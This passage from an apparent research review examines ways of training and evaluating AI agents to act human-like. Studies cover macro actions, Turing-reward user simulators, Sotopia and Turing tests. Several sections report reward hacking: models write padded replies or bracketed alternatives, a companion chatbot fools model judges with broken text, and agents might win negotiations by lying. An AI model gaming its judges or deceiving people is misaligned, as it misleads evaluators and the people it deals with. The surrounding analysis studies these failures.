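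Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. An agent can evidently follow people's conventions and still play to win, but in Diplomacy, fitting in helps an agent to score. The tournament did not test what happens when an agent gets more reward for doing something that the other players think is wrong, as it does with the cups.

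### Choosing only from human movements

A penalty discourages unusual actions, but designers can also remove them from the agent's options. Guo and colleagues did this for simulated robot hands with a method called Macro Action Quantization. A macro action is a short sequence of movements, and sequences of nine steps worked best in their tests. If a hand had ten options at each step, there would be a billion possible nine-step sequences, and people would use very few of them.

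The method starts with 25 human demonstrations of each task, some of which the researchers keep for testing. A network learns to compress each short stretch of movement into one of a small set of codes, and to rebuild the movement from the code and the current situation. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose among the codes instead of controlling the joints directly. Each time the policy picks a code, the hand carries out the whole movement before the policy picks again.

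A single code has to represent a whole stretch of movement, which may include reaching, gripping and making contact. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second level of codes. In its largest version, the policy picks one of 64 fine codes, the program finds the nearest of 16 coarser ones, and the network rebuilds the movement from that.

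Both teams tried their methods with three standard learning algorithms. The table shows average success on four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball.

| Learning algorithm | No restriction | Macro actions | Two-level macro actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% |
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% |

The restriction helped the two weaker algorithms, probably because they no longer had to search through as many useless movements. But it held back RLPD, which had learned to open the door with the back of its hand. RLPD's success at hammering fell from 100% to 56% with macro actions and to 62% with the two-level version, although it still opened the door more than 90% of the time. In both studies, people found the restricted agents harder to tell from humans.

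The advantage of the second level is less certain than the averages suggest. Most of the gain for IQL came from the hammering task, where success rose from 0% to 87%. Each figure also comes from only three training runs per task, and the results for RLPD with macro actions varied widely between runs.

The results show that an agent can move more like a person and still complete its tasks, but none of these tasks is social, so they do not show how it would treat people. In the kitchen, movements taken from the office workers would include both washing a cup and putting one down in the sink, and the reward would still determine which the agent learned to choose.

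## Rewarding an agent for seeming human to a judge

Cloning, penalties and restricted movements all tie an agent to recorded human behaviour. Designers can instead show the agent's behaviour to a judge and reward the agent when the judge thinks it is a person's. The agent can then do things that nobody in the records did, as long as they look human. But this also rewards the agent when it convinces the judge without acting as a person would.

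### Training the judge alongside the agent

In adversarial imitation, the judge is a classifier, a network that learns to tell recorded human behaviour from the agent's. The agent's reward rises with the probability the classifier assigns to the behaviour being human. As the agent's behaviour becomes harder to tell from a person's, the classifier trains on that new behaviour and gets better at detecting it. DeepMind's best agent of 2020 in the simulated house received part of its reward this way.

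If the classifier is given equal amounts of human and agent behaviour, its best possible estimate of the probability that a person took action a is p(a)/(p(a) + π(a)), where p(a) is the probability that people take the action and π(a) is the probability that the agent does. People in the office kitchen leave 70% of cups in the sink. If the agent leaves 50%, the estimate is 0.7/1.2, or 58%, for a cup in the sink and 0.3/0.8, or 38%, for a clean one. Leaving cups earns more reward, so the agent leaves more of them. If it leaves 90%, the estimates become 44% and 75%, and washing earns more. The two estimates are both 50% only when the agent leaves 70% of its cups, so if training settles, the agent matches the population.

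This works only while the classifier keeps learning. If the designers froze it when the agent was leaving half of its cups, leaving a cup would always earn more than washing one, and the agent would end up leaving them all. The same would happen with any fixed judge that scores one action at a time. The expected reward is Σ π(a)·r(a), an average of fixed scores, so the agent maximises it by always choosing an action with the highest score, and has no incentive to reproduce the variety found among people.

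### Turing rewards for simulated users

Wang and colleagues trained user simulators with a fixed judge that gives the 1 to 7 score described earlier. Their method, Turing-RL, first trains a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate real users' messages. During reinforcement learning, the model writes four replies for each situation, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A separate penalty discourages replies much shorter or longer than the real user's reply.

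The data came from 1,288 people talking to chatbots and 1,282 users of 14 Reddit forums. For each user, the simulator received a few earlier conversations and another model's short description of the user's habits. The researchers kept some users and two whole Reddit forums out of training to use in the tests.

The judge was a much larger model, with 397 billion parameters. It gave the real and simulated replies points for responding to the conversation, pursuing a goal the user might have, and matching the user's style and usual length. It deducted points for faults such as copying text or sounding like a chatbot. A fixed rule then turned the difference between the two totals into the score, where 4 meant the judge could not tell which reply was real.

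In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and a chatbot explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The simulated user then asked, "What is the water cycle?" The real user had typed "is it safe to drink the rain". The judge accepted the simulated question as a logical next step but preferred the real one, because this user usually typed in lower case and often left out question marks. The simulated reply scored 3, which gave a reward of (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33.

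Wang and colleagues capped the reward at a score of 5 to guard against reward hacking, which they had seen in preliminary experiments. But a 5 still earns more than a 4 (0.67 against 0.5), so a simulator gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates.

### What 360 people could tell

The researchers compared this reward with several others. One was a similarity reward, for which a judge scored how well the simulated reply covered the main points of the real one. They then recruited 360 people for a Turing test. Each participant read earlier messages from ten users and, for each user, guessed which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often people chose the simulated reply.

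| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 49% | 41% |
| Cloning, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Cloning, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. In chat, the Turing reward did better than both alternatives, but by barely enough to rule out chance. On Reddit, it beat cloning but not the similarity reward.

If the aim is to make the replies indistinguishable, 57% is slightly too high. A participant who knew about this tendency could always choose the reply that seemed less human and be right 57% of the time. The capped reward may have allowed this, since it still favours a 5 over a 4.

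A separate model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more favourable, rating the Turing-trained simulator the most human-like on both kinds of data, by a wide margin in chat. To see which judges were more reliable, Wang and colleagues compared Claude's choices with the majority vote of about six people, for 50 users from each source. Claude identified the real reply at least as well as people did in most comparisons, and about as well on the Turing-trained chat replies.

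A result near 50% can therefore reflect struggling judges as well as a good simulator. Participants took an average of 73 seconds over each Reddit choice, compared with 51 seconds in chat. But they often spotted the Reddit replies from the simulator trained only by cloning, so they were not simply guessing.

Seeming human also depended heavily on style. When the simulator received only the description of a user's habits, without the earlier messages, the model judge rated it about as human-like as before, though its replies were less similar to what the user had really said. GPT-5, which is far more capable than the small simulator, scored poorly as a simulated user because it wrote long, polished replies that sounded like a chatbot. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned to one person's style would be well suited to impersonation and fraud.

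### A judge that rewarded long replies

Gandhi and colleagues had gotten much worse results. Training on a judge's score for matching content lowered the average log-probability of real replies from −3.56 to −4.4, while the score rose to about 1.4 out of 2. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, the score reached about 1.8 and the log-probability fell to −10.2.

These averages appear to be per token (a word or part of a word). If so, the typical probability the model gave to the next token of a real reply fell from about 1 in 35 to 1 in 81, and to 1 in 27,000 with reasoning.

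The trained models had learned to write at great length, repeat details from the conversation and ask needless questions. Some offered several alternative replies in brackets, which gave them more chances to match the real one. The researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but training still produced others.

### Rewarding thoughts that predict real replies

Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding the model's reasoning only for helping to predict what the person really said. Let x be the conversation so far, y the real reply, and z the reasoning that the model writes in between. The probability of the reply is an average over everything the model might have thought:

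p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x)·p(y | x, z), summed over z.

Training directly on the logarithm of this average is unstable. The researchers instead used a quantity L that is never larger and is easier to estimate. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, a result known as Jensen's inequality:

log p(y | x) ≥ L = Σ p(z | x)·log p(y | x, z).

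Suppose someone in the office kitchen asks a colleague about a dirty cup, and the colleague answers, "After my meeting." Half the time the model writes the thought that the colleague is busy, which gives this answer a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it writes that the colleague is annoyed, which gives the answer a probability of 0.2. The overall probability is 0.5, and its log is −0.69. L, the average of the logs of 0.8 and 0.2, is −0.92. If the model learned to write the "busy" thought every time, both −0.69 and −0.92 would rise to −0.22.

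To increase L, training follows its gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest. Both p(z | x) and log p(y | x, z) depend on the model, so the product rule gives two terms. Using the identity ∇p = p·∇log p, each can be written as an average E over reasoning that the model samples:

∇L = E[∇log p(y | x, z)] + E[(log p(y | x, z) − b)·∇log p(z | x)].

The first term is behavioural cloning, since it makes the real reply more likely after whatever reasoning the model has written. The second is reinforcement learning, where the reward for a piece of reasoning is the log-probability of the real reply after that reasoning. In the example, "busy" gets a reward of −0.22 and "annoyed" gets −1.61, so the model learns to think "busy" more often. Subtracting a constant b from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. In practice, the researchers compared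 each reward with the others in a group of 16 samples.

This method raised the average log-probability of real replies to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for cloning without reasoning. In blind comparisons, its replies won against real ones 49.75% of the time, compared with 47.25% for cloning and 36.5% for the original model.

The human study was too small to show that reasoning helped. It had two annotators and 100 replies per model, so the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% is about five judgments out of 200. The annotators also judged which reply was more natural and appropriate, which is not quite the same as guessing which one a person wrote. The judge-trained models won no comparisons, and that result is much harder to attribute to chance.

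### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found that a judge's reward improved their simulators, and that a reward based on log-probability did worse than both judge-based rewards. Part of the explanation is that the judges had different tasks. A long reply that covers every possible point can score well for matching information, but it does poorly with a judge that has to identify the message a particular user wrote.

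The question cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' similarity reward also concerned content, and the replies it produced won 50% and 52% of human comparisons. Their judge was about 50 times the size of the model it trained, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' judge and trained model were copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The larger judge's instructions also penalised unnecessary content and gave no marks for copying. Gandhi and colleagues found that their model's tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive for them to use in training.

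Other safeguards probably helped. Wang and colleagues trained their simulators to imitate real messages before reinforcement learning, and penalised replies of the wrong length. The ceiling may have protected the Turing reward, but it can't explain why the similarity reward, which had no such ceiling, worked.

The judges also had different amounts of information. Gandhi and colleagues used short everyday dialogues with no information about who was speaking. They considered rewarding style and intention, but even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of these correlated only weakly with people's (about 0.35). Wang and colleagues' judge could compare each reply with the same user's earlier messages, which probably made style easier to assess.

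Wang and colleagues did not test the full log-probability method. They left out the cloning term during reinforcement learning because training was more stable without it. Their version therefore learned to produce reasoning that made real replies more likely, but after the initial cloning it was not trained further to write those replies. They also did not include this version in the human test.

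The two sets of results are compatible. Training against a strong judge that has earlier messages to compare can make a simulator harder to tell from a real user, while training against a weak judge of content can make it much worse. Wang and colleagues did not report the probability that their Turing-trained model assigned to real replies, so their results do not show whether the model matched the range of things people say.

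### A companion chatbot that fooled its judges

A strong model can still be a poor judge of whether a person wrote a reply if it sees only that reply. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this kind of judge to train a companion chatbot, which received a reward of 1 if the judge rated a human as the more likely author and 0 otherwise. With leading commercial models as judges, the reward kept rising while the chatbot's text became stranger.

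One sample was a speech about secular morality that broke down into "you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a stated confidence of 95 out of 100 and attributed the broken ending to overflowing emotion.

The researchers collected these strange outputs to test other judges. They also trained two classifiers, one given only the reply and the other given the conversation as well. The table shows how often each judge was right.

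| Judge | Ordinary examples | Collected hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Classifier, reply only | 91% | 91% |
| Classifier, reply and conversation | 89% | 31% |

The classifier that saw only the reply failed during reinforcement learning, although it had looked like the best choice. The chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not make sense in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues considered only the other classifier usable for training, even though it missed most of the collected hacks. Testing on known hacks is evidently of little use for predicting which new ones an agent will find.

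The chatbot's other reward, for empathy, had a similar problem. One reward model chose the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for the judge that the researchers eventually used. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot learned to write longer replies because the first model scored them higher, and it soon reached the maximum length. The problem took longer to appear when the researchers compared each reply with a good reference answer or replaced a graded reward with a 1 or 0.

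Even the better human-likeness reward may have contributed little. On a public test of role-playing chatbots, the original model scored 2.85 for human-likeness. Fine-tuning on example conversations, some written by people, raised this to 3.08, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 3.12.

### Telling the model what was wrong

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the judge write a critique as well as give a score, because a low score alone does not show whether a reply was too polite, too long or out of character. The model uses the critique to try again, and the judge scores the second attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the better attempts without seeing a critique, so the finished model, DITTO, needs no feedback when in use.

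In one training task, the model played a seller who would not accept less than $17.30. Early in training, it was criticized for harsh remarks such as "Don't waste my time again". After more training, it was criticized on the same task for overcomplicated payment schemes instead. This feedback makes the model a more polite and capable seller, but not necessarily a more typical one.

On ten tasks, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and to 0.726 with written critiques. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without critiques. The average combines tasks that reward sounding like a real user with tasks that have correct answers, such as working out what a character in a story believes. Sun and colleagues tested only 100 examples per task, so small differences on any one task could be due to chance.

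The critiques had a clearer advantage in role-plays where characters have private information that they should not reveal. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more likely to leak this information, while the model trained with critiques was better at keeping it secret. A single score can rise even if the model gets worse at one part of the task, but a critique can point out the leak.

### Rewarding success in a conversation

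Some researchers reward an agent for doing well in a social situation, whether or not it acts like a person. In the simulated environment Sotopia, two characters with private goals talk to each other, for example to agree on a price or plan a trip. A model then scores how well each achieved its goal.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10, close to the 5.89 it gave an agent based on GPT-4. People gave them 4.29 and 5.25, so the similarity in GPT-4's scores came mostly from using GPT-4 as the judge.

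In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewarded individual remarks instead of whole conversations. After a conversation ended, GPT-4o estimated how much each remark had helped the speaker reach their goal, maintain the relationship and learn something new. A second model learned to predict the average of each remark's three scores from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions became the reward. When GPT-4o instead scored remarks without seeing how the conversation ended, reinforcement learning brought no improvement over cloning.

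The table compares GPT-4o's ratings of goal completion on the hardest tasks with people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues argue that reward hacking doesn't explain their results, because the improvement also appeared with other model judges, other conversation partners and human raters. But adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 and the human raters' by only 0.09, so most of that increase in GPT-4o's rating may reflect its own preferences.

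The reward did not include believability, and the model's score for it hardly changed, from 8.99 with the 2024 method to 9.01 with the new one. This score was already close to its maximum of 10, but an agent can evidently get better at social tasks without seeming more human. Yu and colleagues say they do not want to build systems that people cannot tell from humans.

Rewarding success can encourage deception. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. In the office kitchen, an agent trying to get cups washed might make up a visit from a health inspector. The reward for maintaining relationships would discourage this only if the judge thought the lie had harmed a relationship.

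## How human-likeness is judged and where the judgments fail

Researchers can test whether a trained agent acts like a person by asking judges to distinguish it from a human, measuring how far its movements are from recorded human movements, or asking people what it was like as a partner. These methods often give conflicting results, partly because judges have mistaken ideas about how people behave.

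### A Turing test with a 1960s chatbot as a check

In early 2025, two language models passed a test close to the one Turing described. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games between American students or online workers. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging text messages with two witnesses, a person and a program, and then chose which one was the person. Both witnesses were trying to seem human. A typical game contained only eight messages.

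The language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa 3.1 each played with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, the researchers told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the other set, they added the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, does not know much about the world and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They also delayed each message to imitate reading and typing.

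The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the person.

| Program | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1, basic instructions | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | 17% | 25% |

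If interrogators had guessed at random, every program would have won about half its games, so a result near 50% proves little by itself. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Its low score shows that interrogators could spot a weak program. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it did not fit their idea of AI, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

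### Seeming more human than people

If a program wrote exactly the range of things that human witnesses write, interrogators would pick it as the human half the time, whatever rule they used, because only chance would separate the two witnesses. A win rate far from 50% in either direction is therefore evidence that the program writes differently from people. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games, which is too high if the aim is to write as people do, as was the 57% for the simulated chat users.

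By this standard, GPT-4.5 with the persona (23 points above 50%) was almost as distinguishable from people as ELIZA (27 points below). Interrogators noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was human. The difference is unsurprising because the model always played the same sort of teenager, while the witnesses were a mixed group.

In the office kitchen, people leave 70% of their cups in the sink. Suppose a judge sees one cup from a person and one from an agent, and has to pick the person's. The judge believes that people are untidy, so always picks the dirty cup, and guesses if both cups are in the same state. If the agent leaves every cup dirty, the judge picks the agent's cup whenever the person washed up, which is 30% of the time, and half the time when the person didn't. The agent's win rate is therefore 65%, because it does what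 the judge expects of people more reliably than people do.

Interrogators in the real test had expectations of this kind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by citing writing style or the flow of the conversation. They were more accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. They also did well when they chose a witness as the human because it did not know something.

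Jones and Bergen argue that a model cannot pass on stylistic tricks alone, because in each game it has to seem more human than a real person. That is true of a model that makes obvious mistakes, but if interrogators associate slang and short answers with people, a model that uses them more consistently than the average witness can beat real people largely through style.

### The test in Finnish

The models that passed in 2025 did so in English, in the United States, with a persona the researchers had written. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish. Models have seen much less Finnish text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

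Each of the 36 participants wrote at least three questions, which another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 both answered. To reduce their own influence on the result, the researchers had the model write its own role instructions from the game description given to participants. They added only a rule to approximately match the length of the person's answer, so that length would not reveal which answer was the model's.

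At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But the sample is so small that, within the margin of error, judges like these might really be right about two times in three.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In about a third of their 178 verdicts on individual answers, they relied on language, especially on whether an answer sounded colloquial. Wrong verdicts exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points in this group. The model evidently wrote casual Finnish well, and some of the people presumably wrote more formally. Judges did better when they looked for personal memories, tastes and feelings, with right verdicts exceeding wrong ones by 14 points. That margin was 29 points when they used what they knew about the weaknesses of language models, but this group had only 24 verdicts.

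### Differences that people miss

Judges can score near 50% because the agent's text is just like people's, or because it differs in ways they don't notice. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these two explanations. People and models explained what was happening in short stories about irony, deception or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 other people then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model. Some had to find the human answer and others the AI answer.

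The researchers also trained a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typing errors and punctuation. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones 98% of the time and GPT-5's 92.5% of the time, so GPT-5's writing was only slightly closer to human writing.

People found it much harder to detect. The table gives their sensitivity, which is zero for guessing, higher for better judges and negative for judges who are consistently wrong. It also shows how well each model judged its own answers.

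| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model, find the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model, find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 did badly at identifying human answers because it treated length as a sign of a human writer, when the longer answers were mostly its own. GPT-5 used the right clues. Its answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's, and human judges made little use of either difference.

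The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and a conversation might give people clues that a single written answer does not. Even so, people's failure to tell a model's text from a person's is weak evidence that the two are the same. People's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Every pair contained one human answer and one AI answer, so identifying either one also identified the other, yet people did clearly better when asked to find the AI answer.

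### Measuring the distance between movements

For robots and game characters, researchers can replace the judge with a calculation. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the steps of two recorded sequences in order, allowing one step to match several, and finds the alignment with the smallest total difference. The Wasserstein distance treats each recording as an unordered collection of positions and measures the smallest average distance the positions must move to turn one collection into the other.

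Suppose a person carries a cup from a desk (position 0) past a halfway point (1) to the sink (2). The person waits a moment before setting off, so four snapshots show positions 0, 0, 1, 2. The table compares this recording with two agents.

| Agent | Positions | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off at once, then waits at the sink | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carries the cup from the sink to the desk | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |

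For the agent that sets off at once, DTW matches both of the person's 0s with the agent's single 0, and the person's single 2 with both of the agent's 2s, so the DTW distance is zero. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 because two of the four positions have to move by one. For the agent that goes the wrong way, the Wasserstein distance is zero because the agent and the person occupy the same positions equally often, but their paths don't align well under DTW.

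The DTW distance does not measure delays, although a pause can matter socially, as when a driver waits to let someone else go first. The Wasserstein distance does not account for order, which can distinguish clearing away a cup from putting a dirty one back on a desk.

Guo and colleagues used both distances for their simulated robot hands. To compare tasks, they turned each distance into a score,

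1 − (d_agent − d_human)/(d_random − d_human),

where the three values of d are the distances to human recordings from the agent, from other human recordings and from an agent that moves at random. An agent as close to people as they are to one another scores 1, a random agent scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random.

For DTW, the researchers averaged the distance between every agent recording and every human recording. Like accuracy, this can favour an agent that always does the most common thing. An agent that always leaves its cup differs from a random office worker 30% of the time, while two random workers differ 42% of the time, so the agent would count as closer to people than they are to one another. The human standard was also weak, because the researchers had only two or three test recordings per task.

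### Distances compared with human judgments

The table compares DTW scores for the positions each agent passed through with the results of Guo and colleagues' video test, in which 19 people tried to pick out the human demonstration. Both are averages over the four tasks.

| Agent | DTW score | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 | 13% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 24% |
| Behavioural clone | 0.16 | 24% |
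| IQL with macro actions | 0.63 | 32% |
| SAC with macro actions | 0.56 | 34% |
| RLPD with macro actions | 0.56 | 39% |

Macro actions, which restrict an agent to movements learned from people, made a large difference both to the calculated distance from human recordings and to people's judgments. The two measures otherwise agreed on little. IQL was much closer to the recordings than SAC but fooled fewer people, with or without macro actions. People in a later study thought that agents trained with IQL touched objects with mechanical precision and force, which would barely affect a distance averaged over a whole movement.

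An agent can also get a good distance score and still fail the task. In the hammering task, IQL and SAC with macro actions both scored above 0.9 for the similarity of their actions to people's, but neither ever drove in the nail.

The best agent's 39% means that people mistook the real human for the machine in about two comparisons out of five. With 76 judgments per agent, the margin of error is about 11 points, so this agent may have been close to passing. Luqman and colleagues repeated the test with 22 people. Their best two-level agent fooled judges 43% of the time, compared with 37% for the best agent of the earlier design. With so few judges, that difference could be due to chance.

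Both teams also ran a ranking test, in which either video could come from an agent. In the first study, the human videos won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with macro actions won 71%. In the second, the human videos won 71% and the same type of agent won only 48%. The agent's score probably fell because it faced stronger opponents, not because it had become less human-like. The first study included many weak agents, such as plain SAC, while the second compared only people and agents with macro actions. A ranking score therefore depends heavily on which agents take part. By contrast, the share of judges fooled in direct comparisons with people barely changed between the two studies (39% and 37%).

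The videos were not typical of the agents, either. For each agent and task, Luqman and colleagues ranked 25 attempts by success and human-likeness and drew the clips from the best five. The human recordings had peculiarities too. One evaluator mistook a person's attempt to move a ball for a machine's because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. The person had been operating the simulated hand remotely, which makes such corrections more likely.

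### How people judged movement in a game

In their 2023 navigation study, Milani and colleagues showed 192 people six pairs of short game videos each. The typical judge was right 83% of the time about the two agents that swung the camera and hit walls. The researchers then penalized sudden turns, collisions and slow progress during training, and gave the agent a wider choice of turning angles. The typical judge was right about this version 50% of the time.

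Judges looked for smooth movement, a clear sense of purpose and sensible responses to the surroundings. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but inaccurate judges were more likely to treat it as a sign of AI, apparently because they expected AI to move perfectly. Experience with video games did not make judges more accurate, and their confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. They were about as confident when judging one of the clumsy agents as when judging the agent they could not tell from a person.

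The judges also interpreted the question differently when asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judged physical realism, objecting that nobody could jump down so far without being badly hurt. Another judged how people play games, and thought that bumping into a wall was human because players get distracted and look away. Of 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 clearly concerned how people play games, 2 concerned real movement and 40 could have meant either.

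### Judgments by people who deal with the agent

Watching a video of an agent is a poor substitute for working with it, but live tests are slow and hard to control. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes this problem for the agents in the simulated house. People played about 2,200 five-minute sessions with each agent, and they gave easier instructions to weaker agents, which inflated those agents' scores.

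Automatic measures were cheaper but less trustworthy. One was the average log-probability that an agent gave to people's recorded actions, which counts every step equally. Suppose a recording of someone's tea break has 1,000 steps, and only one determines whether the cup gets washed. An agent that gives the person's choice at that step a probability of 1% instead of 99% lowers its average by less than 0.005. Most steps in the DeepMind recordings were similarly unimportant, and in many the person did nothing.

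As a compromise, the team built the Standardised Test Suite from 160 situations in recorded games between people, such as the moment when one player asked another to touch a certain candle with a pillow. The program replayed the game up to that moment and then let the agent take over. Annotators watched the result and marked the first clear success or failure. Each agent attempted each situation ten times, and the process took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing needed.

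To check the suite, the team ranked a set of agents by each measure and compared each ranking with the one from live play. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The suite's correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks with automatic scoring and 0.46 for log-probability.

The suite measures whether the agent did what someone wanted, so an agent could score well while moving in a way no person would. It also leaves out most of the interaction involved in working together. The recorded partner cannot react once the agent departs from the recording, so the team had the partner do nothing from then on. The agent could not ask the partner what they meant or hand them an object.

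Another approach is to ask people whether they want to keep interacting with the agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play a game called Coins, in which two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins in a small room. In the basic version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained selfish agents that took every coin they could and considerate agents that learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made clumsy versions of both by overriding half of their moves.

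In the last of three experiments, 301 people played one round with an agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the points people had scored (R², a measure of how well a model fits, was 0.243 against 0.101). Each extra step on the five-point warmth scale roughly doubled the odds that someone would stay with the agent. Competence made no clear difference in this experiment, and in the other two people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, probably because a selfish agent is easier to tolerate when it is clumsy than when it is efficient.

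These ratings come closer than any Turing test to measuring whether people find an agent's conduct acceptable. One participant, for example, wrote of feeling anger and hatred towards a selfish agent. But the ratings do not measure human-likeness, because an agent can be more considerate than most people. An agent may also be popular because it is easy to exploit, and some participants felt guilty about how many points they had taken from the considerate agents.

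### Short meetings, spectators and local knowledge

Most of these tests are very short. Rounds of Coins lasted a minute, and the navigation videos averaged between about 8 and 15 seconds for the two older agents. Tests this short can't show habits that appear only over time, such as always washing one's cup. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only five questions, and final verdicts were about as close to chance as verdicts on single answers. More time may not help judges who keep relying on the same misleading clue.

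Spectators are at a further disadvantage because they watch a recording and cannot provoke the agent. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's test did best when they said something odd. But the game can distract judges who take part. Milani and colleagues cite earlier games in which players had to identify the bots while competing against them, and some neglected the judging.

Beliefs about AI affect the results of both kinds of test, and these beliefs change. People once expected machines to be weak at conversation and strong at arithmetic. Many now expect them to be polite and fluent, and so take rudeness, slang and clumsiness as signs of a person. Training an agent to satisfy such judges could make it ruder and clumsier than the people it is supposed to resemble.

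The result also depends on who the judges are. The students in Jones and Bergen's test were harder to fool than the online workers, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about places to eat or the latest slang. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They treat the Turing test as a test of membership in a particular group. On this view, an agent that passes with American students has shown only that it can pass as one of them, and it might still break the social rules of an office in Helsinki.

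### Moments when a norm is at stake

An agent's manners are hardest to judge from conversations in which nothing goes wrong. If a quarrel occurs in one conversation in 50, a judge who reads 20 conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no quarrels, and therefore of learning nothing about how the agent behaves during a quarrel.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, tried to solve this by putting the judge inside the simulated world. In a game about a family of five, a language model played one member and tested the others against 32 criteria written by people, such as whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does it, or how a character reacts when a relative cheats at a game, lies or breaks a promise. For each criterion, the judge looked up recent events, planned a situation, created it through ordinary speech and action, and watched what the character said and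 did next. It could then give a verdict or try again.

The researchers compared this judge with two others that used the same language model but could only study records of the game. One read the record straight through, and the other could search it.

| Judge | Reached a verdict | Reached a verdict on conflict and broken norms | Agreed with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 19% | 33% |
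| Searches the record | 54% | 22% | 40% |
| Takes part | 92% | 100% | 70% |

The judges that studied records found enough evidence to assess conflict and broken norms in only 5 or 6 of 27 cases, because the family rarely quarrelled without prompting. The published totals suggest that the judge that could search and the judge that took part were each right in roughly two-thirds of the verdicts they gave, so the judges that studied records were not necessarily worse at interpreting what they saw. The judge that took part had more evidence to assess, but it still missed 40% of the failures that people had identified and did poorly at judging whether characters remembered earlier events.

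In the office kitchen, a judge of this kind could play a colleague who leaves a dirty cup on the agent's desk, or who blames the agent for the full sink. The judge might give the answer away, for instance by hinting that a decent colleague would wash up. Ryu and colleagues screen out plans that do this. Provoking the agent also does not measure how often it would misbehave on an ordinary day.

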